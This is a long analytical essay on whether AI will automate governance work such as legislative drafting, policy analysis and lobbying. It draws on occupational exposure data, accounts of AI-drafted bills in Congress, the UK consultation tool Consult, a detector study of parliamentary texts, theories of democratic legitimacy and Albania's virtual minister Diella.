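The data are worst for the jobs most distinctive to governance. O*NET has only a partial profile of *Legislators* and does not plan to complete it. The profile's update record shows that analysts wrote the task list in 2006. It has no data on abilities, which Felten's method requires, so that method cannot be applied to legislators. Eloundou and colleagues' method needs only a task list, but legislators are not among the most exposed occupations named in their paper or the 34 with no exposed tasks.

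BLS assigns a category to every occupation in its projections. Where a study lacks a score for an occupation, BLS predicts one from the other studies and the occupation's broad group. It did this for 75 occupations. If legislators are among them, their category partly reflects how exposed other managers are.

One of the few figures for legislators comes second-hand from Singulariki, a website that repackages job data. It reports that the International Labour Organization's 2025 index puts legislators' average task exposure at 31%, with most of their tasks in the band for work that isn't exposed. Singulariki gives 43% for public relations professionals. These figures fit the idea that elected office is less exposed than communications work, but they don't show how either compares with research.

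O*NET doesn't have even a partial profile for lobbyists. Its *Occupation Keyword Search* returns public relations specialists for "lobbyist", followed by ushers, lobby attendants and ticket takers. The profile of *Public Relations Specialists* describes people who promote a public image, and lists answering media requests as their first task. The 80.6% that human raters gave this occupation is therefore mainly a score for press officers, whose work is very different from persuading committee members to support a bill.

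Even a better task list would miss some of what makes these jobs hard to automate. One task listed for legislators is approving appointments. Casting the vote takes seconds, so AI can hardly halve the time, and a measure of time saved doesn't capture that the appointment is invalid without the vote. Another is analysing what a proposed law would do, which AI can now speed up a great deal. The list separates these tasks, although a legislator's analysis matters mainly because the legislator also has a vote.

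Relationships are hard to capture in a task list for a similar reason. A lobbyist's letter and the follow-up call are separate tasks, and a model can write the letter. But the legislator may read it only because the lobbyist has been reliable for ten years. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that if task lists don't represent how people do most of their work, their analysis "would largely be invalidated".

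Lists of research tasks also leave out tacit knowledge, such as knowing which surprising result is probably a bug, so it would be a mistake to correct the scores only in governance's favour. The omissions make both sets of scores less reliable, and nobody has measured which set would fall further after correction.

### Exposure and employment

Even accurate exposure scores wouldn't show how many jobs will remain. Suppose the legislative analyst's ten tasks take equal time and AI halves the time for the eight exposed ones. The whole job then takes

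$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$$

of the time it used to. A legislature with ten such analysts could get the same work from six. But if cheaper analysis led members to ask for two thirds more of it, all ten would stay busy. Something like this happened to bank tellers, as Tomlinson and colleagues recount. Cash machines took over a core part of the job, yet the number of tellers rose, because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. Whether legislators want two thirds more analysis is doubtful, since they have little time to read what they already get.

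An occupation's exposure category is a poor guide to its employment projection from BLS. Web developers and customer service representatives are both in the highest category, along with 204 other occupations. According to TechInformed, BLS expects employment between 2025 and 2035 to grow by nearly 4% for web developers and fall by 5% for customer service representatives.

The same projections count against premise 2. BLS expects the number of political scientists to fall by 2% over the decade, while the number of computer and information research scientists grows by nearly 22% and that of data scientists by 35%, partly because of demand for AI systems. An earlier BLS outlook, which the Nevada college CSN still displays, projected 7% growth for political scientists between 2022 and 2032. If governance were the safer field, the outlook for political scientists should have improved since then.

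However, these forecasts are weak evidence about AI. The earlier outlook covered only 6,200 political scientists, so a 2% fall is roughly 120 jobs and could have causes unrelated to AI. BLS also says it generally adjusts its projections for new technology conservatively, and only where the evidence is convincing. Its growth figures for researchers cover all computer and information research scientists and all data scientists, of whom alignment researchers are a tiny part.

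Actual employment in politics since 2023 is harder to follow. The federal categories group lobbyists with public relations workers, and the category for legislators includes only elected officials, so legislative staff are spread across other occupations. Lobbying registers and legislatures' payrolls would be better sources, but researchers would still have to separate the effect of AI from the effects of elections, budget cuts and changes in registration rules.

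The evidence on exposed occupations in general is mixed. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) matches Copilot scores to government employment and wage data. An accompanying Chicago Fed presentation reports that the occupations with the highest scores grew overall between 2019 and 2024, but most of that period came before people used chatbots much at work. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reports that employment in 18 exposed occupations fell by 0.2% in the year to May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8%. Losses were largest among customer service representatives and some kinds of secretaries and salespeople, whose work has little in common with policy analysis.

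Tomlinson and colleagues cite other research that finds little or no effect on pay, hours or unemployment, and some that finds employers hiring fewer young workers in particular roles. A similar decline in hiring for governance work would probably affect junior analysts first. It might not show up in federal figures for years, because there are so few political scientists and many policy analysts work under other titles.

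## How legislatures and governments already use language models

Legislatures and government departments have now used language models long enough to show some of what happens in practice, whereas exposure scores only estimate what AI could do. The clearest time saving is in sorting the public's responses to government consultations, which takes hours instead of weeks. In bill drafting, AI speeds up the first draft, but lawyers spend longer checking it. AI also gives some users, such as state legislators without staff, help they didn't have before.

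### The office that repairs AI-drafted bills

In the US House of Representatives, the Office of Legislative Counsel turns members' ideas into legal text. If a member wanted to introduce the testing bill, a lawyer in the office would settle how it defines "developer" and which existing laws it amends. Members' staff now often bring the office a draft from ChatGPT or Claude. *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*, an article in The Next Web, recounts Politico's interviews with eight current and former officials who had worked in or with the office. One person who had advised the office on the technology said that its lawyers spend longer fixing AI-drafted bills than they would spend writing them from scratch.

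That is one anonymous adviser's estimate, not based on recorded times. But Warren Burke, who runs the office, gave Congress a similar warning in March 2026: "In the near term, we are bracing for AI to expand our workload." He added that text from outside the office often takes significantly longer to review and revise, whether a person or a computer wrote it. So part of the problem is older than chatbots. Outside drafts probably take longer because a lawyer has to work out what the author wanted before correcting them.

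Politico's sources described three typical errors. Wade Ballou, who led the office until 2024, said AI has difficulty determining whether funding should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. AI drafts may also define "state" as only the 50 states, which can exclude Washington DC and tribal nations from a federal programme. They also cite existing statutes incorrectly. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* adds that staff who let AI write the draft don't have to learn the issue as deeply, so they may be unable to explain a clause's purpose when the lawyer calls to ask.

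Suppose a staffer takes ten hours to draft a bill and a lawyer takes ten to review it. If AI cuts drafting to one hour but raises review to 14, the total falls from 20 hours to 15, but the same lawyers can handle 29% fewer bills. The numbers are invented, but they show how AI can save labour overall and still slow down the process.

Hiring can't quickly relieve the office's workload. Ballou (2024) told Congress that a new drafter needs a two-year apprenticeship, typically with two senior attorneys who also have bills to write. The office had 78 attorneys in the first session of the current Congress, up from 47 in 2018, but 58% of them had less than ten years' service, compared with 40% in 2018.

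There is better evidence that AI makes drafts slower to process than that it has increased the number of requests. The 72% rise cited by Politico comes from Burke (2025), *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, and covers only the first 60 days of this Congress, when the office received 5,623 requests, compared with 3,271 in the same period of the previous one. Over the first 13 months, it received 23,239, only 5.7% more than the previous 21,979. This means that after the first 60 days, requests fell by about 6%, from 18,708 to 17,616. The two sets of figures may not count requests in exactly the same way, but if AI had caused the early rise, the rise should have grown as more staff started using the tools. The longer-term growth in legislation also started before chatbots. House members introduced 6,536 bills in 2015 and 2016, 9,709 in 2021 and 2022, and 10,564 in 2023 and 2024.

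Lawyers may also never review some AI-written text. To reduce its backlog, the office created a "formatting only" track for clients who bring their own text and don't want legal review. This frees lawyers for other bills, but AI makes it much easier for clients to bring their own text. Among the bills that either chamber had voted on, Politico found none written entirely by AI.

### Whether better models would solve the problem

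Citation errors should be the easiest to remove, because software can check a reference against the US Code. The House's Comparative Print Suite already does something close to this. It shows how a proposal would change existing law and returns an error when it can't place a change with confidence. A drafting model that had to pass each amendment through such a tool would make far fewer of these errors than a general chatbot does.

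Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use 'Byrd Bot' AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026) reports that the Republican Study Committee, a group of conservative House members, used a specialised drafting tool to prepare a $1.6 trillion package of spending and tax cuts. The Byrd Bot searches documents and writes text intended to comply with the Byrd Rule, which limits what Congress can put in certain budget bills. A single rule with a long record of past decisions is a good target for a specialised model. But evidence that the text complies will come from the Senate rather than the group that commissioned the bot.

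The choice between a tax credit and a grant is different because it depends on whom the member wants to help. An ordinary tax credit does nothing for people who owe no tax, whereas a grant can reach them. A better model would prompt the staffer to specify this, as a good lawyer does. But somebody who understood the policy would still have to answer, and a staffer who had skipped the research might accept whatever the model suggested. Better models should therefore cut repair time considerably, but some of the work of finding out what the sponsor wants would remain.

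The lawyers' lack of AI tools makes the problem worse. Charlotte Lee, who helped design the Comparative Print Suite, told Politico that members and interest groups can write with AI while the office's lawyers can't use commercially available AI. Some of the office's staff are evaluating Microsoft Copilot for legal research and similar tasks. If the House let its drafters use current models to find errors, they might fix drafts faster even if the incoming drafts didn't improve. Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist who has worked with the office, still expects the growing volume of drafts to make the office's problem much worse.

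### Programmes in states and national governments

Virginia uses AI mainly to revise rules it already has. In July 2025 its governor, Glenn Youngkin, ordered all state agencies to use software from the start-up Vulcan Technologies as part of a drive to cut regulation by a third. McQue explains in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws* that the software scans regulations and guidance for passages that agencies could streamline, and can also propose new text with supporting citations. Officials would probably never review the state's entire rulebook this often by hand, so much of this is additional work rather than work taken from people. The one-third target was a political choice made without the software.

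Monique Priestley, a member of Vermont's House, regularly uses chatbots to summarise bills, compare other states' laws and test changes to her drafts. While researching how states protect the data they hold, she found a California law, contacted the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and then introduced a bill based on that law. Vermont's legislators have no offices or paid staff, so the chatbot wasn't replacing a research assistant. Priestley says she always has another person check the results. She says policy staff worry that lobbyists will hand AI-written amendments straight to a committee chair without a lawyer's review, though she knows of no case so far.

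The Trump administration reportedly plans to draft federal transportation regulations with Google's Gemini. In April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a new office to draft laws and propose amendments with AI, and officials predicted that lawmaking would become up to 70% faster. Other countries may not see the same gain. The UAE's rulers don't need an elected legislature to approve a law, so faster drafting removes more of the delay there than it would in Washington. McQue found no regulations that require a human to draft legislation, but a California lawmaker now wants to stop AI from writing that state's laws (WBAA, *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write*, 2026).

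### AI-written text in two parliaments

*Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,209 written statements to the UK Parliament, which mostly come from ministers, and 13,565 motions from members of the Swedish parliament. Of the British statements from the first four months of 2026, 15% had at least one paragraph suspected of being AI-written. In September, Euronews' *Politicians are letting AI write speeches and laws without telling voters* (2026) reported that researchers had found AI-written text in up to 15% of parliamentary speeches in the two countries, but the study didn't look at speeches.

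To build a detector for each language, the researchers started with 1,400 texts from before public chatbots. Gemini summarised each text, and then a model wrote a new version from the summary alone. Gemini wrote all the Swedish versions, while Gemini and GPT-5 mini each supplied half of the British ones used in training. A simple classifier then learned which words and pairs of words distinguish the human texts from the AI texts. It scores a passage as

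$$s = \alpha + \sum_i w_i f_i$$

where $f_i$ records how often word or pair $i$ appears, $w_i$ is its weight and $\alpha$ is a constant. Weights are positive for features typical of AI, such as "United Kingdom", and negative for features typical of people, such as "UK". The classifier labels a passage as AI-written if $s$ is zero or more. No single word decides the result. When the researchers replaced several telltale words in one AI-written passage, its score fell from 13.6 to 2.9, still above the line.

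| Texts | Flagged as a whole | At least one flagged paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| UK, 2021 | 0.13% | 2.4% |
| UK, January–April 2026 | 2.1% | 15.5% |
| Sweden, 2021–22 | 0.03% | 1.0% |
| Sweden, 2025–26 | 6.5% | 9.4% |

Chatbots weren't publicly available in 2021, so the flags from that year are almost certainly false alarms. On single paragraphs from its test set, the British classifier wrongly flagged 6.2% of the human ones and the Swedish classifier 4.3%. For the figures in the table, the researchers reduced such errors by ignoring short paragraphs and scores close to zero. If 2.35% of purely human British statements still trigger a false alarm, and the classifier catches every statement with AI text, the true share in 2026 is

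$$\frac{0.1545 - 0.0235}{1 - 0.0235} \approx 0.134$$

or about 13%. It could be lower, because the classifier already flagged 3.5% of British statements in 2022, when ChatGPT was available only for the last month, and political language may have kept drifting toward what the classifier takes for AI. It could also be higher, because people can edit AI text until the classifier misses it. The whole-text figures are more trustworthy, with one false alarm in each country's first period, and they show a smaller but still steep rise.

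None of the texts disclosed AI use. The study can't show how much time AI saved or whether anyone lost work to it. A minister's statement usually passes through several officials, and a flagged paragraph might be an official's own argument rewritten by a chatbot.

### Sorting consultation responses

British government departments run around 500 public consultations a year and have to analyse the responses. The government built a tool, Consult, that groups free-text answers into themes. Horton (2025) reports on its use in a review of the water industry that informed the decision to abolish Ofwat, the regulator. The tool sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours, at a cost of £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking its output. Manual sorting would have taken weeks. If 22 hours was the experts' total working time, they had about 1.6 seconds per response, so they must have checked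 themes or samples rather than every answer.

The government also compared Consult with two groups of human experts, according to MLex's *UK govt AI tool accelerated decision to abolish water regulator* (2025). The tool agreed with at least one group 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison flatters the tool, since it had two chances to match. A fairer figure is possible if each judgement was a simple choice of theme. The humans disagreed in 45% of cases, so in at least 38% of cases the tool must have matched both groups at once, and it can't have done so in more than 55%. Its average agreement with a single group was therefore between

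$$\frac{83 + 38}{2} = 60.5\% \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{83 + 55}{2} = 69\%$$

That is still better than the humans' agreement with each other, though by a good deal less than the headline suggests.

*Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* reports that Consult's F1 score was 0.76 in an earlier test on responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. This score combines the share of the tool's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds. If the two shares were equal, about a quarter of its labels were wrong and it missed about a quarter of the correct ones. Scottish officials called the analysis a useful starting point. DSIT, Britain's technology ministry, said departments would soon use Consult on major consultations without officials reviewing every response.

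The government thinks Consult could save 75,000 working days and £20 million a year. But it also estimates that it spends £20 million a year in total on this analysis, so saving that much would mean eliminating nearly all of the cost. That might happen if departments used Consult for every consultation and checked its output as lightly as in the water review. Even a much smaller saving would make this the clearest case of AI replacing policy labour in government. Consult replaces people who read and label responses, and ministers still decide what to do about the water companies. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation* covers a separate tool for the same job, which suggests that departments see a need for this kind of software.

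### Bill summaries at the Congressional Research Service

The Congressional Research Service, which provides nonpartisan analysis to Congress, tested whether six language models could summarise bills accurately and found that they couldn't. Its director, Karen Donfried, told the Committee on House Administration that she wasn't confident in AI models' accuracy and would rather members brought their questions to her staff.

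The service then split the job into steps and looked for ones that AI could do. One of the first is identifying bills about to reach the House or Senate floor, so that analysts know which to summarise next. People still write the summaries, and the aim is to produce more of them. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026) reports that the Library of Congress, the service's parent institution, has asked for $5.4 million for its own AI platform. Donfried said that training a model on legislative data could eventually allow AI to write the summaries.

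Priestley already uses chatbots for the same task in Vermont. The difference is probably in the consequences of a mistake. If her summary gets a clause wrong, a colleague can ask her about it, but members of both parties rely on the research service to be right. Without the error rates, outsiders can't tell whether the six models did badly or narrowly missed a strict standard. Legis1, which covers Congress, notes that some critics find the service too cautious. It also warns that staff who can't get a quick summary there may turn to ChatGPT, which has less oversight.

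### Official and unofficial adoption

*From Shadow to Institutional AI* (Rey, 2026) cites preliminary data from the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the global organisation of parliaments, showing that 88% of parliaments report using AI. The figure doesn't show how much they use it, and a parliament that only transcribes debates with AI could answer yes. It may also miss "shadow AI", where members and staff use tools their parliament hasn't approved. Officials from 23 parliaments discussed shadow AI at a meeting in Rome in May, and the meeting's report treats it as a sign that the approved tools don't meet people's needs.

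Individual use in Congress has spread quickly. Colin Raby, an AI specialist who worked for a House member, told the Washington Examiner that no staffer in the office had a ChatGPT account when he arrived. He later guessed that two thirds of the staffers he worked with used it daily. The Washington Post (2026) reported that this summer an aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted a chatbot's answer into the public record of a defence bill, including a time stamp and the words "Claude responded". Luna wasn't embarrassed and said most staff use such tools. Some of this use is authorised, since the House has conditionally approved paid versions of several chatbots, including Claude, according to Roll Call (2026).

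Chile's Chamber of Deputies requires a colour-coded label on every institutional document, and nobody can cite a fully automated document as an official source. Mauritius wrote its rules before building a portal that uses the parliament's own records.

Official tools arrive much more slowly than chatbots spread. Roll Call (2019) reported that drafting lawyers were already testing the House's bill-comparison tool and that, according to a House official, it might be ready the following year. Seven years later, those lawyers still can't use commercial AI. OpenAI's researchers, by contrast, greatly widened their use of coding agents in about eight months. Laboratories have the advantage that their researchers build the tools, choose which ones to use and can rerun a failed experiment, whereas a wrong citation in a bill may become law.

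This gap gives premise 2 some support, but the protection is uneven. Approval rules and high standards of accuracy slow automation for lawyers who draft bills and for research service analysts, but those rules can change even if the models don't improve. Aides in a member's own office have much less protection. If a chatbot can write the briefings, the member can leave a junior post unfilled without waiting for Congress to act.

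## Whether democratic legitimacy keeps the work human or only the final decision

The House could let its drafting lawyers use commercial AI next year, and better models could meet the Congressional Research Service's standards. Democratic legitimacy might last longer as a barrier, because it concerns who is entitled to make a decision, regardless of skill. If laws bind people only when other people make them, better AI won't change that. But it isn't obvious how much of the lawmaking people have to do themselves. Before its vote, the testing bill needs months of analysis, drafting and persuasion, and most of the jobs that premise 2 is supposed to protect are in those stages.

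### What legitimacy means

Philosophers usually treat legitimacy as a moral standard. Enoch, in *On Estlund's democratic authority*, summarizes David Estlund's definition, under which a state is legitimate if it may issue and enforce its commands because of the process that produced them. Authority is the further power to create duties. An agency could therefore be morally permitted to fine a developer under the testing bill even if the developer had no moral duty to obey. Buchanan (2002), in *Political Legitimacy and Democracy*, draws a similar distinction and considers legitimacy more important for judging political power.

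Survey researchers use "legitimacy" in a different sense, to mean that the public accepts a government as proper and worth supporting. A government can have one kind of legitimacy without the other. Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, warn that voters may reject an AI system even if it is transparent, fair and produces good decisions. People may also get used to a system that wrongs them and accept it. Surveys can show how long public refusal is likely to last, but not whether it is justified.

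Starke and Lünich also distinguish input, throughput and output legitimacy, as research on the EU commonly does. Input legitimacy comes from who decides and whether they respond to citizens, throughput legitimacy from an open and accountable process, and output legitimacy from good results. For the testing bill, the input is the election that put the legislators in office, the throughput includes hearings and published drafts, and the output is whether the tests catch dangerous models. AI might greatly improve the output without adding to the input.

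### Why political decisions might have to stay with people

One argument is that voters have to authorise whoever rules them. *Public conception of political authority* holds that an institution has legitimate authority when it acts "in our name" and not merely "for us". Its rules must reflect citizens' own perspective, so that they can regard the rules as their own and take responsibility for them. An AI that nobody put in charge would fail this test however much good it did. But voters could put one in charge, perhaps by referendum, and legislatures already delegate decisions to unelected agency staff, so the need for authorisation doesn't obviously rule out an AI that has permission to govern.

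Accountability is harder for an AI to satisfy. Voters can remove a legislator who backed a bad bill, and legislators know it. Operators can switch off a model, but that doesn't make anyone answer for the harm. A human who chose to rely on the model can answer for that harm. So this argument requires a person to take the blame, but that person need not have done the work.

The third argument is about reasons that citizens can understand and contest. In *The threat of algocracy*, Danaher (2016) worries about public decisions that depend on algorithms too complex for people to follow. He considers this at least as serious a problem as secrecy. His argument runs roughly as follows:

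1. A decision-making process is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits their opportunities to do either.
3. So it threatens the legitimacy of public decisions, even if the decisions themselves are good.

Danaher models this on Estlund's argument against epistocracy, or rule by those who know most. Estlund argues that being right about what to do doesn't entitle anyone to be in charge. Danaher considers two responses, resisting such systems and accommodating them in a way that keeps people involved. He expects neither to succeed without risking other things people value about making decisions together.

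In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, the philosopher Seth Lazar uses the term "Automatic Authorities" for computer systems that exercise power over people by determining what they may know, what they may have and what options are open to them. He argues that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to tell whether those in power are governing them legitimately, which they can do only if the powerful can explain their decisions. Suppose an agency fines a developer because a model gave its safety report a high risk score. Neither the developer nor anyone else can tell from the score alone whether the agency used its power properly.

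### Replies from people who care more about results

People who judge governments mainly by results can accept much of this and still prefer AI decisions. If an AI would prevent deaths that a human committee would not, the victims of the committee's mistakes have a complaint too. Human decisions can also be opaque, since a legislator may vote for a bill to please a donor and give the public a different reason. Enoch also points out that it isn't obvious how democracy is connected to legitimacy or authority.

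Some philosophers also question whether opacity is wrong in itself. They argue that it matters when it leads officials to violate their obligations to the public, and that an algorithm has no such obligations, so the usual standards for human rulers may not apply to it. This argument is weak for any system likely to exist soon, because the government or company running it will have those obligations. Another objection is that a government can be legitimate even when ordinary people can't tell that it is. If so, explanations are valuable, but Lazar is wrong to make them a condition of legitimate rule.

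The disagreement is about whether a fair process matters apart from its results. Anyone who defends AI decisions by their results also has to be able to measure those results. This is difficult for AI safety law, because the main result of the testing bill would be that some disaster didn't happen. It would be much easier for an AI that chose the cheapest adequate bid for a road.

### What survey experiments have found

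Starke and Lünich's experiment comes closest to testing how much human involvement people want. They asked 572 people about three ways of deciding the EU's annual budget. In the first, politicians decided alone, as they do now. In the second, an AI system decided alone. In the third, the AI suggested budgets and the politicians chose among them.

Respondents in Starke and Lünich's study tended to regard decisions made by AI alone as illegitimate. They considered the existing arrangement, in which politicians do everything themselves, the most democratic, so they rated input lower when AI suggested the options. But they rated the process and the results no differently when politicians chose from the AI's suggestions. The researchers had predicted that this mixed arrangement would also score lower on process.

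"No differently" needs some caution. If the respondents were split evenly and each rated one arrangement, there were about 190 in each group. The standard error of the gap between two groups, measured in standard deviations, is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{190} + \frac{1}{190}} \approx 0.10$$

so the experiment would miss a true gap of 0.2 standard deviations about half the time. People may have disliked the AI's suggestions a little without the study detecting it.

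The experiment also dates from before most people had used a chatbot, and it asked about a hypothetical budget. Starke and Lünich cite a 2019 survey in which 25% of Europeans were already at least somewhat in favour of letting AI make important decisions about running their country.

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, a 2025 review of attitude studies, describes a 2023 Belgian experiment suggesting that more human involvement and a way to appeal could improve citizens' views of government AI. AI may also make human decisions more acceptable. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues showed people decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who explored an AI-supported visualisation of other participants' experiences and beliefs trusted the process more and rated it as more legitimate. The study had only 181 participants and tested AI as a way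 of explaining disagreement, not as a decision-maker.

The important result for premise 2 is the budget experiment's third arrangement, in which politicians choose from a list that AI wrote. The politicians keep their jobs, but the people who used to write the list may not. Respondents disliked this less than full automation. A more useful experiment would keep the legislators' vote the same in every version and vary only who wrote the briefing, telling one group of respondents that AI had replaced the analysts.

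### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that Diella, an AI assistant on the government's services website, would become a minister. He promised that it would make public tenders "100% incorruptible". Diella's legal position was always weaker than the title implied. The decree that appointed Rama made him responsible for the "creation and functioning" of the virtual minister, according to Manila Bulletin's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025). In DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), the legal expert Sokol Hazizaj says that the constitution's idea of a minister is inseparable from a physical person who answers to citizens. DW found no evidence at that time that Diella was deciding anything. Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reports that a video of Diella addressed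 parliament during Rama's speaking time.

Thirty-nine opposition members asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of two decrees that concerned Diella, and in October 2026 the court refused. In its statement, which Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026) prints in full, the court said that using AI cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, responsibility or accountability. But it decided the case on narrower grounds, finding that the decrees affected only Rama and set no general rules it could review, and that the members lacked standing to bring a dispute between branches of government.

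The full judgment followed on 9 November. According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the court described Diella as an AI program for processing data in public procurement, with no legal capacity or rights of its own, so the constitutional rules on who may be a minister don't apply to it. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down.

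The court's decision clearly supports the view that public office belongs to people, but it protects very little human work. In the court's view, Diella has no power, so everything it does counts as an act of Rama's government. The government can therefore give the program as much of the procurement work as it likes, provided a person remains responsible. It is unclear whether Rama could really answer for a large number of tenders. The people who build such a system also have to be held responsible, because using a program doesn't stop its developers or the officials who choose its data from wanting bribes. Diella's creators have figured in corruption investigations, according to Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania*.

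### Where politicians and AI leaders draw the line

On 4 November 2026 Roberta Metsola, the president of the European Parliament, warned its members against relying on AI to write laws. *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws* (Kitson, 2026) reports that she said they must remain personally responsible for every legislative decision. *Metsola tells MEPs not to rely on AI when drafting laws* (Griera, 2026) quotes her as saying that drafting an amendment with AI "cannot replace fundamentally the constructive debate with a colleague". She also wants the Parliament to disclose its use of AI so that voters can hold members to account.

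The current disclosure rules apply to the wrong people for that purpose. Staff have had to label AI-assisted work since 2024, but members don't have to say when AI helped them write an amendment or a speech (Stanciuc, 2026, *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking*). Binding members may require changing the Parliament's rules of procedure. Eight days after Metsola spoke, the Parliament voted by 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, for a resolution saying that AI should not replace political responsibility or lead to purely automated political decisions. The resolution also accepts that AI can support lawmaking, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026).

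Maggy Krell, a member of the California Assembly, wants to put a similar limit in the state constitution. Her amendment, which she planned to introduce on 7 December, would prohibit AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking and invalidate any law made in violation of the ban. It would need two-thirds majorities in both chambers and then the voters' approval. Legislators could still use AI to research, compare and summarise laws. NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used* (2026) reports that Krell didn't explain how anyone would determine that AI had replaced a human decision. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told NPR that such a ban has to be precise about what it forbids and whom it applies to.

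A workable test is hard to imagine. A court could check whether members voted, but they always will have. It could ask who wrote the text, but staff already write much of it, and members sometimes adopt lobbyists' drafts with few changes. If courts struck down every law whose sponsor hadn't personally worked through the alternatives, many laws that predate chatbots would fail too.

AI company leaders had a similar argument in late November. Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some people at Anthropic think humanity should eventually hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. Meta's Alexandr Wang and OpenAI's Sam Altman spoke against a "handover" of society or a loss of "agency and control", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Anthropic's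 chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) quotes him in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* as saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes".

Amodei distinguished AI governing people, which he opposes, from AI carrying out particular tasks. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) lists his examples of tasks, which include driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish. He thinks more freedom for AI is clearly desirable in many such cases. The distinction is clear for driving, but most governance work consists of tasks that contribute to governing. Writing the testing bill resembles writing software, but whoever defines "developer" in the bill decides which companies the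 state can punish. None of these leaders was discussing policy analysts' jobs, and their views would all allow AI to write every bill, as long as people voted on the results.

### What a signature protects

Legitimacy may protect only the final decision, which is the main weakness in using it to defend premise 2. If it requires only that the 535 voting members of Congress cast the votes and take the blame, it protects their jobs, plus those of judges, governors and heads of agencies. The analysts, drafters and advocates around them are far more numerous, and AI could do all of that supporting work before a human signs. Chatbots already write part of what ministers and members put on the parliamentary record, and nobody has treated those texts as invalid.

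The best reply is that a signature doesn't provide accountability if the person signing can't understand the decision. Suppose the director of the testing agency approves a fine on a model's advice and the developer challenges it. Reading out a justification the model wrote would satisfy a very weak version of Lazar's requirement. A stronger version needs someone who can find out whether the stated reason is the real one, notice what the analysis left out and recommend a different decision, and a director with hundreds of cases can't do that alone.

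Stanciuc reports that Alessandro Chiocchetti, the European Parliament's secretary-general, described a case in which an AI tool gave a member wrong legal advice and the Parliament's lawyers needed two days to prove it wrong. Without those lawyers, the member would have been fully responsible for a mistake that nobody at the Parliament could identify.

How many jobs this reply saves depends on how thorough the review has to be. In an invented example, an agency makes 40 decisions a week and each takes people 30 hours to prepare, which adds up to 1,200 hours of work, or 30 full-time staff. If AI does the preparation and people spend six hours on each decision, enough to understand it and look for faults, the agency needs six staff. If the director spends only six minutes on each, review takes four hours a week and the agency needs no analysts. A serious standard of accountability, with six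 hours of review per decision, therefore saves a fifth of the jobs. It would save all 30 if easier preparation led the agency to make five times as many decisions and it still reviewed each one properly.

Six hours may be too low. Calo warns that legislators who depend on AI may never learn to write laws, and the same could happen to reviewers. The House's drafting lawyers learn by drafting. A person who has only ever approved AI drafts may not recognise a missing definition, so an agency might have to keep some staff doing work that AI could do, to keep them competent to review it. On the other hand, AI can explain a decision as well as prepare one, which would shorten the review. Using the same model for both would be risky, because it may miss the same problem both times.

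However, this is an argument about what institutions ought to do, and they may not do it. Metsola's planned guidelines would tell members to check AI's work, which is a start. But Albania's court required only that responsibility stay where the law puts it, and Krell's amendment has no test for whether a legislator understood the bill. In the British water review, experts probably didn't check every answer the AI tool had sorted, and the government plans to check less in future. Public pressure may not help much either, if people mind AI-written options as little as the budget experiment suggests. Governance staff who want legitimacy to protect their jobs would probably have to campaign for rules that require real review, and for money to pay for it.

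The reply applies even less to advocates, because they don't hold public power and have no official decisions to explain. A union negotiator needs the members' authority to make a deal, but a think tank that lobbies for the testing bill can send a draft without anyone's permission. If a lobbyist's text can become legitimate law once legislators vote for it, an AI's text presumably can too. An advocate's job might stay human because legislators want to deal with a person they know, but that preference depends on trust more than on legitimacy.

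## How far lobbying and coalition-building depend on personal trust

An experienced lobbyist knows things that nobody has written down, such as which committee member still resents the sponsor of a testing bill. The lobbyist also has relationships that lead people to return calls and believe promises. AI may acquire much of the knowledge without gaining the relationships.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

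The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." Studying the theory of the motorcar, for example, can't replace a driver's skill. The economist David Autor used this idea in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014) to explain which jobs resist computers. A conventional program follows rules that someone has to write down, so computers struggled with work that needs common sense, adaptability or creativity, where even experts can't state the rules they follow. By this reasoning, computers were unlikely to replace lobbyists, because nobody can write a rule for telling when a committee chair's "I'll take a look" means no.

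Machine learning weakens the argument, as Autor recognised at the time. A model that learns from human examples can infer rules that people apply but cannot state. Language models can write a tactful letter although no programmer defined tact. Tacit knowledge is now a weaker barrier to automation, and is most effective where models have few examples to learn from.

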